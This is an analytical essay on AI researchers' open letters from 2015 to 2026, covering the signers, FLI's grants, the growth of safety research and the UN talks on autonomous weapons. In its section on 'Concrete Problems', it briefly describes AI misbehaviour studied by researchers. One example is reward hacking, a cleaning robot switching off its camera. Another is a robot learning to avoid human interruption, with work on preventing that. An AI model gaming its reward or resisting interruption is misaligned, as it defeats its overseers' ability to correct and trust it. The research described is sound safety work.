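The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 71% for worsening inequality. Machines with the wrong goals ranked lower. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the newest report from Grace's group, AI Impacts, has a more pessimistic subtitle,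 "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Which letter matched majority opinion

The January letter recommended expanded research, a position most surveyed researchers shared by 2022. In 2016 just under half did, though supporters outnumbered opponents by about four to one. Some of the 41% who were content with the priority the research already had may also have agreed with the letter, because Elon Musk's gift had already paid for some of the expansion it called for.

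At least by 2019, most AI researchers agreed with the July letter's signers that AI researchers should not build autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether most also supported a ban.

Serious worry about superintelligence was a minority opinion among researchers, so readers who took the January list as thousands of experts warning about it were misreading the list. In 2016, about 8% of survey respondents thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, which is probably the best available estimate of the share of researchers who were seriously worried when the letter was still recent. If 90% of those researchers and 60% of the rest would have signed a mild letter, as in the earlier invented example, only about 12% of the signers would have been seriously worried.

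## Who signed when later letters asked for more

If researchers signed the January letter because signing required almost nothing of them, they should have been slower to sign later statements that required more. Six such statements appeared between 2017 and 2026. This section follows seven prominent January signers through them: Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Oren Etzioni, Eric Horvitz and Peter Norvig (Google's director of research and Stuart Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook).

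| Statement | Request | Who would bear the cost | Researchers who signed | Of the seven, signed | Of the seven, absent or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Follow 23 broad principles | AI developers, in general terms | 1,797 | LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis | Hinton, Etzioni, Norvig, Horvitz |
| Lethal autonomous weapons pledge (2018) | Take no part in making or using such weapons | The signers | No separate count (2,400 individuals at launch) | Bengio, Hassabis | LeCun, Hinton, Etzioni, Norvig, Horvitz |
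| Pause letter (March 2023) | Stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months | A few AI companies | No separate count | Bengio | LeCun, Hinton, Hassabis, Etzioni, Norvig, Horvitz |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody in particular | Over 100 AI professors | Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Norvig, Horvitz | LeCun, Etzioni |
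| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | Companies trying to build it | No separate count | Hinton, Bengio | LeCun, Hassabis, Etzioni, Norvig, Horvitz |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | The signers' employers | Over 1,100 AI company employees, not all of them researchers | None confirmed | All seven |

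A name in the last column does not mean that the person refused. The organizers did not publish lists of the people they had invited.

### The totals

Letters that demanded more drew more signatures. The Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 for the Statement on Superintelligence, nearly twelve times as many as for the January 2015 letter, which only recommended research. A mild appeal in February 2024 for world leaders to take a longer view of climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI has 2,672. The pattern is more likely because far more people had heard of AI by 2025, and because blunt demands spread more easily online, than because people prefer to sign drastic demands.

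The counts are also hard to compare. Two months after the pause letter appeared, one report put its signatures at over 50,000, but the letter's page now shows 31,810. The Future of Life Institute (2016) says every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review, so the larger figure may include names it later rejected.

Among the later letters, only the Asilomar Principles have published separate counts for researchers and other signers. Researchers make up 1,797 of the 5,720 signers, or 31%, about twice their share of the July letter. But more researchers signed the July letter (2,981), even though it called for a ban and the principles did not. The principles may have had less publicity. The names of individual signers are better evidence than any of these totals.

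### The Asilomar Principles

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, to find principles that the AI community already shared. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers compiled a list from published reports and revised it after surveying the participants. Small groups at the meeting then proposed changes. After a final survey, the organizers kept only the versions that at least 90% of participants supported, which removed most of what anyone there would have refused to sign.

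The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) still goes further than the January letter. It mentions "catastrophic or existential risks" and includes a principle on superintelligence, neither of which appears in the January letter. It also calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. But it sets no deadlines, and it calls for efforts to reduce risks "commensurate with their expected impact", so a researcher who expected no impact could accept it without doing anything. LeCun signed, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* uses him as its example of a signer who was skeptical of existential risk.

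Two signers drew opposite conclusions from the principle that advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus about them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording but said "this principle bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that concern a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Both had also signed the January letter. Weld's case shows that someone could sign a text despite disliking what it implied.

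### From a ban to a promise

The signature lists on autonomous weapons allow a closer comparison, because the letters covered the same subject but first made demands of governments and later of the signers themselves. At least six of the seven signed the July letter. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, which reprinted the letter when it had 15,178 signatures, lists all but Bengio among the first dozen researchers. The reprint shortened the list, so Bengio may have signed too.

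In August 2017, 116 people from robotics and AI, many of them company founders or executives, wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, both signed. The accompanying press release called for a ban, but the letter itself was more cautious, according to the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017). As in January 2015, the publicity overstated what the signers had agreed to.

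The Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* asked signers to restrict their own conduct. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reported that over 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch in July, and quoted Max Tegmark as saying that AI leaders were "shifting from talk to action". The total has since reached 5,218, less than a sixth of the July 2015 letter's.

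Hassabis and Bengio are near the top of the pledge's list. The other five are not among its prominent names or the several hundred that follow. All five had been near the top of the July list, so FLI would probably have placed them similarly if they had signed the pledge at its launch. Of the six people known to have demanded a ban from governments, only Hassabis seems to have signed the pledge.

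That fits the theory that signers drop away as signing becomes more demanding, but the pledge also made a broader moral claim. Its signers agreed that the decision to take a human life should "never be delegated to a machine", whereas the July letter had opposed only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Some researchers could accept the July letter's position but not the pledge's. Employers may also have mattered, since LeCun, Norvig and Horvitz all worked for large technology companies. But Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, signed, so working for Google cannot fully explain Norvig's absence.

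A wider comparison gives a similar result. The Future of Life Institute displays 86 prominent signers on the January letter's page, and at least 22 of them also signed the pledge, including Bart Selman, Toby Walsh, Murray Shanahan and all three founders of DeepMind. Nobody knows how many of the other 64 were invited to sign it.

The pledge restricted only some of its signers. The Sisters of St. Francis, one of the organizations that signed, were unlikely to deal in weapons anyway, and most professors of computer science gave up nothing they wanted to do. The promise meant more for Clearpath Robotics, which could have sold robots to armies, and for the more than twenty Google engineers who signed, because their employer had recently worked for the Pentagon. Rick Smith, whose company Axon makes Tasers, could sign because the pledge covers only lethal weapons. How much DeepMind and the other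 companies gave up also depended on whether they kept their word.

### Two statements in one spring

FLI's pause letter and the extinction statement came out about ten weeks apart in 2023, so AI had hardly changed between them. The pause letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Only a few companies could have trained such a system. Bengio, Russell, Selman and Moshe Vardi signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

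The signers of the one-sentence extinction statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Norvig, Hinton and Bengio among them. Horvitz also signed. The press release counts three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

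At least five of the seven signed the extinction statement, although it expressed a much more alarming belief than anything in the January letter. Only Bengio is known to have signed the pause letter. Evidently, a warning of extinction put off fewer of them than a demand that a particular company stop what it was doing. Hassabis would have been asking his own laboratory to stop. Horvitz worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and had co-written a paper on GPT-4 that the pause letter cited as evidence of how capable AI had become.

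Other explanations are possible. Hinton left Google between the two statements so that he could speak freely. The pause letter contained many claims, any of which could put a reader off. David Krueger, who proposed the extinction statement, wanted a single sentence because more people could agree on it. By the end of May, the pause letter had also drawn the first ridicule, which may have made the next statement easier to sign.

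The company heads may also have had something to gain. Critics suspected that the extinction statement served as publicity or a way to influence regulation, because talk of extinction makes a company's products sound powerful. A signature from a professor without a company is better evidence of belief. Selman, one of the calmer signers in 2015, signed both 2023 statements.

The organizers of the extinction statement also openly wanted the effect that Michael Chwe described. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that it can be hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that it was meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

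### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for either 2015 letter. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signer connected to MIT, and asked each for a half-hour interview. People without time to talk could fill in one of two online forms. The students received 37 contributions from 143 emails (26%) and interviewed 21 signers. FLI had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers before publishing the letter, so many of these early signers had signed at its request.

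Almost none of these signers had much hope for a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Several thought a pause was the wrong step, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signer had not read all of it.

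Vardi, who had also signed in January 2015, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. He told Struckman and Kupiec that "doomsday is not upon us" and that he was concerned with present dangers, such as polarization and lost jobs. He signed more because of who else was on the list than because of the text. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including some from industry, agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

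Some signers' views conflicted with the letter's central request. Perilli did not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", though he did want outsiders to be able to examine its training data. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, favored strong regulation of industry but said that it "should not inhibit research". By contrast, James Koppel, a programming researcher, thought six months was far too short and that nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4, because even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

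The signers mainly wanted to get someone's attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted the public to understand AI better. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

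All the respondents thought companies were developing AI too fast, though they worried about different consequences, including misinformation, unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies. A signature on the pause letter was therefore good evidence that the signer wanted more caution, but poor evidence that they wanted a pause or feared extinction. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up." Someone who signed the January 2015 letter could have reasoned the same way.

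This small study was written for a university course. About three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those who gave two students half an hour may have had unusually complicated opinions to explain. Struckman and Kupiec did not interview anyone who had refused to sign. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after a month of public criticism of the letter, so some signers may have exaggerated their original doubts. Participants also read and approved how the paper presented them, which guards against misquotation but let them tidy up their reasons.

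The study also concerns a much more demanding letter, written eight years later, so it cannot show what share of the January signers disagreed with the text or had not read it. But the interviews weaken the invented example's assumption that only 5% of unworried researchers would sign a demanding letter. That share could be much higher when nobody expects the demand to be met and the burden would fall on somebody else if it were.

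### Letters since 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it. Taken literally, this was the most restrictive request of the six, but a professor who was not trying to build superintelligence gave up as little by signing it as by signing the pause letter. In March 2026 FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which demands that AI serve humanity. The declaration does not display the number of signatures.

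In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their signatures are better evidence of concern than those of outsiders because they had more to lose. Their own employers would have to slow down if governments ever used those tools, and some signers may have risked annoying their managers. But they asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. The seven names are little help here, because a letter from company employees had no obvious place for outsiders such as Bengio and Hinton.

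### What else had changed

AI and the industry changed greatly between 2015 and 2023. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI who attended the San Juan conference and helped draft the pause letter, told Brustein that 2015 lacked "giant companies competing with one another". A six-month pause would have been a much smaller sacrifice for DeepMind then, so Hassabis might have signed such a letter in 2015 and still refused in 2023.

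By contrast, progress in AI made Bengio and Hinton more worried. Bengio is the only one of the seven confirmed on five of the six later lists. He was still calm about superintelligence when he signed the first two, so those signatures were not a sign of growing alarm.

LeCun is the best test case because his opinion of the danger hardly changed. He signed the January letter, the July letter and the Asilomar Principles, but later publicly opposed the pause and did not sign the extinction statement. A change of mind cannot explain that pattern. Competition between companies might help explain why he opposed the pause, but it does not explain why he didn't sign the extinction statement, since signing would not have harmed his employer and the heads of rival laboratories did sign. The simplest explanation is that he did not believe the extinction statement, and that he could sign the January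 letter without believing it.

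## Whether AI research changed after the January letter

The January letter recommended more research on robust and beneficial AI, and more research followed. Elon Musk's money, which paid for dozens of projects, is the easiest link to trace. It is much harder to tell whether the letter changed what other AI researchers worked on, because Nick Bostrom's book, fast progress in machine learning and several new institutions could have had the same effect.

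### Musk's gift

Musk publicly announced his $10 million gift on 15 January 2015, four days after FLI released the letter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted him that day as "today committing" the money, and CSER (2015) welcomed the gift the same day. Conn later wrote that Musk had announced it at the end of the San Juan conference, which closed on 5 January. Both accounts could be right if he told the participants before the public.

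The order matters because Musk gave the signatures as his reason for donating. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, and he agreed with them. The letter did not contain the word "safety", so his description was stronger than its text. In its July announcement of the grants, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also credited the "widespread agreement" with moving him to give. But Musk had been warning about AI for months before the letter and already advised FLI, so he might well have paid for safety research without the letter.

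FLI then invited proposals only for research that aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable, according to *Communications of the ACM*. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far surpassed its abilities at the time, but near-term problems qualified if solving them was a likely first step. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and in July FLI chose 37 of them, about one in eight.

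Only $6 million of Musk's money was available for the first round of grants. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker then attached to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought FLI would otherwise have to reject promising proposals, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). FLI reported awards of $7.1 million, but the individual amounts in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page now lists $6.5 million.

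### What the signers proposed

At least 14 of the 37 lead researchers had signed the January letter, counting only the 86 prominent signers whom the Future of Life Institute (FLI) displays on the letter's page. The last column below shows how many publications FLI credited to each grant by the end of 2016.

| Lead researcher | Subject of the project | Award | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Research center on AI policy | $1,500,000 | 2 |
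| Stuart Russell | Learning human values from behavior | $342,727 | 3 |
| Francesca Rossi | Ethical principles in group decisions | $275,000 | 4 |
| Benja Fallenstein (MIRI) | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 | 6 |
| Tom Dietterich | Detecting unfamiliar situations | $200,000 | 1 |
| David Parkes | Economic rules for many interacting AIs | $200,000 | 2 |
| Daniel Weld | Ethical limits on planning systems | $200,000 | 0 |
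| Michael Wooldridge | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 | 2 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Summer program for gifted students | $88,050 | 0 |
| Moshe Vardi | Meeting on AI and jobs | $69,000 | 0 |
| Paul Christiano | Human oversight of capable systems | $50,000 | 0 |
| Adrian Weller | AI systems that police other AI systems | $50,000 | 0 |
| Katja Grace | Forecasting AI's progress and effects | $49,310 | 0 |
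| Bart Selman | How quickly AI could surpass people | $24,950 | 0 |

These 14 received $3.4 million, about half of the total, including $1.5 million for Bostrom's center. Bostrom, Fallenstein and Grace already worked on the long-term risks of AI. Their grants helped them do more of that work but are not evidence that the letter drew anyone new to the subject.

The less worried signers proposed research that reflected their views. Vardi planned a meeting in Washington about automation and employment. Selman planned to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, to test his doubts about a sudden leap in intelligence. Weld pointed out that planning software cannot tell good side effects from bad ones, a problem similar to one he and Oren Etzioni had raised in 1994.

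None of the other famous skeptics led a project. Yann LeCun and Eric Horvitz worked for companies, and the grants were only for universities and nonprofits. Yoshua Bengio and Etzioni worked for eligible institutions, but FLI did not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear whether either applied.

### New work and relabeled work

Researchers who want a grant have a reason to describe their existing work in the funder's terms. Open Philanthropy, the co-funder, wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it had become somewhat more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the applicants would have done anyway.

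Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the companion document and had by then joined Open Philanthropy, gave his opinion of the funded projects. He thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed to him promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. Another eight went to people or organizations in the effective altruism movement, who he thought would probably have done something similar anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because he had not studied the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the grant competition he was assessing.

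The publications are better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) claims 43 peer-reviewed papers and lists about that many publications, though these include a MIRI working paper and an Oxford technical report. About half of the 37 lead researchers have at least one entry. Judging by the titles and FLI's short summaries, at least a third of the entries are on topics that AI researchers had studied for years, such as probabilistic inference, formal verification and privacy.

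Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 for work on reliable probabilistic reasoning and has four papers on the list. One was already online in October 2015, about a month after most of the projects started, so he and his co-authors must have begun it earlier, and it can hardly count as a change of direction. The paper may still be useful for safety, since the companion document asked for better verification and FLI argued that the paper's method could make statistical models easier to verify.

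Other papers were clearly new. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues introduced *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot both score points according to the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot has to learn these preferences from what the person does, and the person has a reason to teach it. In older methods, the machine simply watched someone pursuing their own goals.

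Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, both signers, studied a robot that people sometimes interrupt. If the robot loses points whenever people stop it, it may learn to avoid them. Their method makes the robot disregard interruptions when it learns which actions earn points, so it has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions. The companion document had recommended research on this kind of problem. Armstrong already worked on AI risk at Bostrom's institute, but the joint paper with DeepMind brought the question into a leading industrial laboratory.

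The competition funded few projects in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. FLI told finalists that a $100,000 project had a much better chance than a $250,000 one. GiveWell suspected that this pressure to keep budgets small partly explained the small number of deep learning projects and led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. Many winners had three-year budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

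### Safety at the big conferences

Toby Walsh organized the first International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society, held at AAAI's conference in January 2015, within weeks of the letter. Conferences choose their workshops months in advance, so the organizers must already have been interested in the subject. The Future of Life Institute was therefore wrong to list the workshop among the results of the San Juan meeting, the open letters and the grants.

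In July, MIRI wrote that IJCAI and NIPS would both have sessions on AI safety for the first time. The letter could have influenced these sessions, but so could FLI's staff and volunteers, three of whom helped organize the NIPS symposium in December. The symposium's title, "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning", was much broader than safety. According to Conn, job loss was the danger that almost all the speakers agreed on. Andrew Ng of Baidu compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of traveling to Alpha Centauri. He was glad that others studied the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it.

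Ng's answer shows how a subject can become respectable without attracting many researchers. Safety researchers could now present their work in sessions at major conferences, and students could attend without seeming eccentric, but other researchers did not have to change projects.

The sessions became more technical in 2016. Steinhardt's workshop at ICML, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", was about systems that keep working outside their training conditions. FLI's grants supported it, and Open Philanthropy thought it had helped build the field. FLI's total of 87 grantee workshops is less impressive because it includes workshops that grantees only took part in.

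### From the companion document to "Concrete Problems"

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the field's standard research agendas. Two of them, Steinhardt and Christiano, had signed the January letter. The lead author, Dario Amodei, had reviewed proposals for FLI's grants as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

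The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which can go wrong in five ways:

- *Side effects*: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- *Reward hacking*: it earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- *Scalable oversight*: it cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional answers.
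- *Safe exploration*: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: it learned to clean offices and behaves dangerously in a factory.

The companion document already covered much of this under the heading of validity. Distributional shift involves false assumptions about the world, while side effects and reward hacking come from wrong requirements, as in the document's example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt so it can collect it again.

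However, *Concrete Problems* set aside economics, law and policy, and mentioned security only as a related problem. None of its five problems concerned formal proofs, which had their own heading in the companion document. It also argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence. Its five problems were ones that a machine learning researcher could test on existing systems, and it suggested experiments for doing so.

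The paper cited both the letter and the companion document only briefly, as earlier calls for safety work. Funding was a more direct connection, since Christiano's FLI grant supported his share of the work. He had proposed to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done if consulted, which is close to scalable oversight. Amodei had reviewed proposals for the grant competition, and Open Philanthropy thought it possible that this had made him more engaged with safety, but was not confident about it.

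Some of these topics soon entered mainstream machine learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Amodei, Shane Legg and three colleagues trained a system by having people compare pairs of short video clips of its behavior. A second model learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. This let human judgments guide far more behavior than anybody had time to watch. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

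*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Legg, Orseau, Viktoriya Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers, introduced small environments for testing reward hacking, side effects and resistance to interruption. Several signers therefore went on to do influential safety research. However, those with the clearest record, such as Christiano, Legg and Orseau, were already interested in advanced AI when they signed, and the list FLI displays includes many more people who did no comparable work.

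### How much safety research there is

Counts of safety papers depend heavily on how "safety" is defined. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, found a significant increase in research activity since 2015. That timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but also with almost every other explanation.

In 2024 Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that researchers published about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. The annual number more than quadrupled over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. The broad definition included work on reliability and interpretability, much of which an engineer might do without any interest in catastrophic risk. The 43 papers that FLI claimed for its grantees would be less than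 1% of the safety articles published in an average year.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used a different category, "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety and security. It found 1,278 such papers at leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 992 in 2023. These figures can't be added to Georgetown's or compared with them directly, because a paper on biased hiring software, for example, might count toward only one of the totals.

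A narrow count would be much smaller. MIRI estimated that fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. Growth rates since then can look very high because the field started so small, even if most AI researchers never changed what they did.

### The case for a turning point

The organizers and their allies believed the San Juan meeting had changed the field. Nate Soares of MIRI called January 2015 "the turning point" and expected some people to look back on the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment research. Open Philanthropy, which sent people to the meeting, wrote that it seemed to make many prominent participants take AI safety more seriously, including people who had shown no previous interest in it. All of them had reason to want the meeting to succeed, though Open Philanthropy also criticized FLI's management of the grants.

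Apart from Musk's gift, the best evidence for the letter's influence comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of American computer science. According to Open Philanthropy, NSF program director Hector Munoz-Avila contacted Russell, whose name was near the top of the letter, partly because of it. A private list of worried researchers would not have prompted that contact. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals, which invited research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. MIRI had mentioned talks with the NSF in July 2015, which supports this account.

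Open Philanthropy also suspected that a program on "explainable" AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was connected to the interest around FLI's competition, but it had no specific evidence.

The growth of safety research has several rival explanations. *Superintelligence* grew more popular throughout 2015. Deep learning was improving so quickly that researchers had new reasons to think about powerful systems and new failures to study. Conn also lists commitments from the end of 2015 of $15 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and $1 billion for the launch of OpenAI. The OpenAI commitment was for AI research in general, but it was about 140 times the size of FLI's first round.

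Some of the new funders were interested before the letter existed. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* explains that its staff were already trying to learn why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments about AI risk, and paused that work when they heard about the coming conference. They might have funded safety research later without it, though perhaps fewer established academics would have been willing to apply.

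The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the rival causes. Musk read Bostrom's book, paid for FLI's grants and helped found OpenAI. If the book led him to the conference and the letter led him to announce his gift, both helped cause the research that followed. The evidence doesn't allow a precise division of credit, but the letter probably brought some money and official attention sooner, and progress in AI probably did much more to sustain the growth afterwards.

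### The missing study

A better test would compare each early signer with a non-signer in the same subfield who had a similar age, employer, citation record and number of earlier safety papers. An investigator would then measure what share of each group's papers were about safety before and after 2015. If that share rose from *S*₁ to *S*₂ among signers and from *N*₁ to *N*₂ among non-signers, the estimated effect of signing is (*S*₂ − *S*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁).

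Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signers' share rose from 2% to 8% and the non-signers' from 1% to 5%. The estimated effect of the letter would be 2 percentage points, which is the signers' 6-point rise minus the non-signers' 4-point rise. Someone who looked only at the signers would attribute all 6 points to the letter.

No study appears to have compared the later work of researchers who signed the January letter with that of researchers who didn't. Even in a good study, it would be hard to account for researchers who were already becoming interested in safety in late 2014. They would have been more likely both to sign and to write safety papers later, so signing would seem to have an effect even if it had none. If the letter worked mainly by making safety respectable, it would have encouraged non-signers as well, and the comparison would miss that effect. Some researchers may also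 have begun to label the same kind of work as safety research. An investigator could reduce this problem by asking experts to classify papers without seeing the authors' names or any mention of safety in the title.

A cleaner test would compare the later publications of applicants who narrowly won grants with those of applicants who narrowly lost, since the two groups should have been about equally interested in safety beforehand. FLI evidently had a rough ranking, because about eight of the 37 winning projects were below the line for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. This test would measure the effect of the money, but not how much of the money the letter had brought in.

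## Whether conduct on autonomous weapons changed after the July letter

More than eleven years after the July letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, no treaty bans them. The subject has stayed on the United Nations' agenda, and some researchers have turned down military work or resigned over it. The letter was only partly responsible for either. UN talks had begun before it appeared, DeepMind's founders had already ruled out military work, and no signer had promised to refuse such work.

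### The UN agenda

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in early 2013, and late that year the treaty's members agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The July letter came out about three months after the 2015 meeting.

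The organizers did not claim to have raised the issue. Their press release, published on Robohub as *World’s leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), urged the UN to support a ban and quoted Toby Walsh endorsing "the call by a number of different humanitarian organisations". Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he hoped to "help move the UN talks along". Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) welcomed the signers to a movement it described as already growing rapidly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' introduction to a debate on the subject, *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, noted that the letter echoed arguments the campaign had made since 2013. Stephen Goose, the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division, was one of the endorsers in Portside's reprint.

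The letter added the authority of people who built AI. Asaro, in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, considered it significant for that reason and compared it to the letter in which Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine other scientists and intellectuals warned about nuclear weapons. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* pointed out that the letter was also more direct than the UN meetings, which had produced no binding proposal. But diplomats had already heard from AI researchers before the letter. Stuart Russell had addressed their meeting in April 2015, as had Heather Roff of the University of Denver, who also signed in July.

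In November 2015 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to continue the talks, and in 2016 they replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. To credit the letter with this, we would need to know of a government that was ready to end the talks but changed its mind because of what AI researchers thought. Nobody seems to have named one. The UN's *Final report* (2025) traces the expert group to "Decision 1" of the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, but procedural documents record mandates and would be unlikely to mention an open letter even if it had influenced delegates.

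Belfield (2020) gives the most generous assessment in *Activism by the AI Community*. He thought AI researchers and their allies had played key roles in establishing the UN process and had put autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda", though they had not won a ban or stopped military research. Belfield was not a detached observer, since he worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had helped support the San Juan conference. He was also judging six years of activism, including viral videos and private conversations with diplomats, rather than the letters alone.

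Some evidence suggests that governments noticed this kind of appeal. The Dutch government's online archive, Officiële bekendmakingen, contains the 2017 letter from company founders, which urged the treaty's members to "double their efforts" at the expert group's first meeting. The July letter probably also helped the campaign, by attracting press coverage and giving campaigners famous names to cite. But the campaign had put the subject on the agenda without the letter, and would most likely have kept it there.

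### Eleven years without a treaty

Russell (2022) counted 30 countries in favor of a treaty banning autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia worked together against it. He also wrote that such weapons already existed and that some were being used in conflicts at the time. If so, the letter was right that they were "years, not decades" away, a forecast Ganascia and colleagues had doubted. However, Russell was defending his own forecast, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack.

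Support for negotiations grew. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, 46 countries had said by November 2025 that the expert group's draft was a good enough basis to start negotiating. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory committee (UN transcript, 2026). It agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether the instrument should be legally binding. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. These figures measure different things, since a government can vote to negotiate an "instrument" without wanting a ban.

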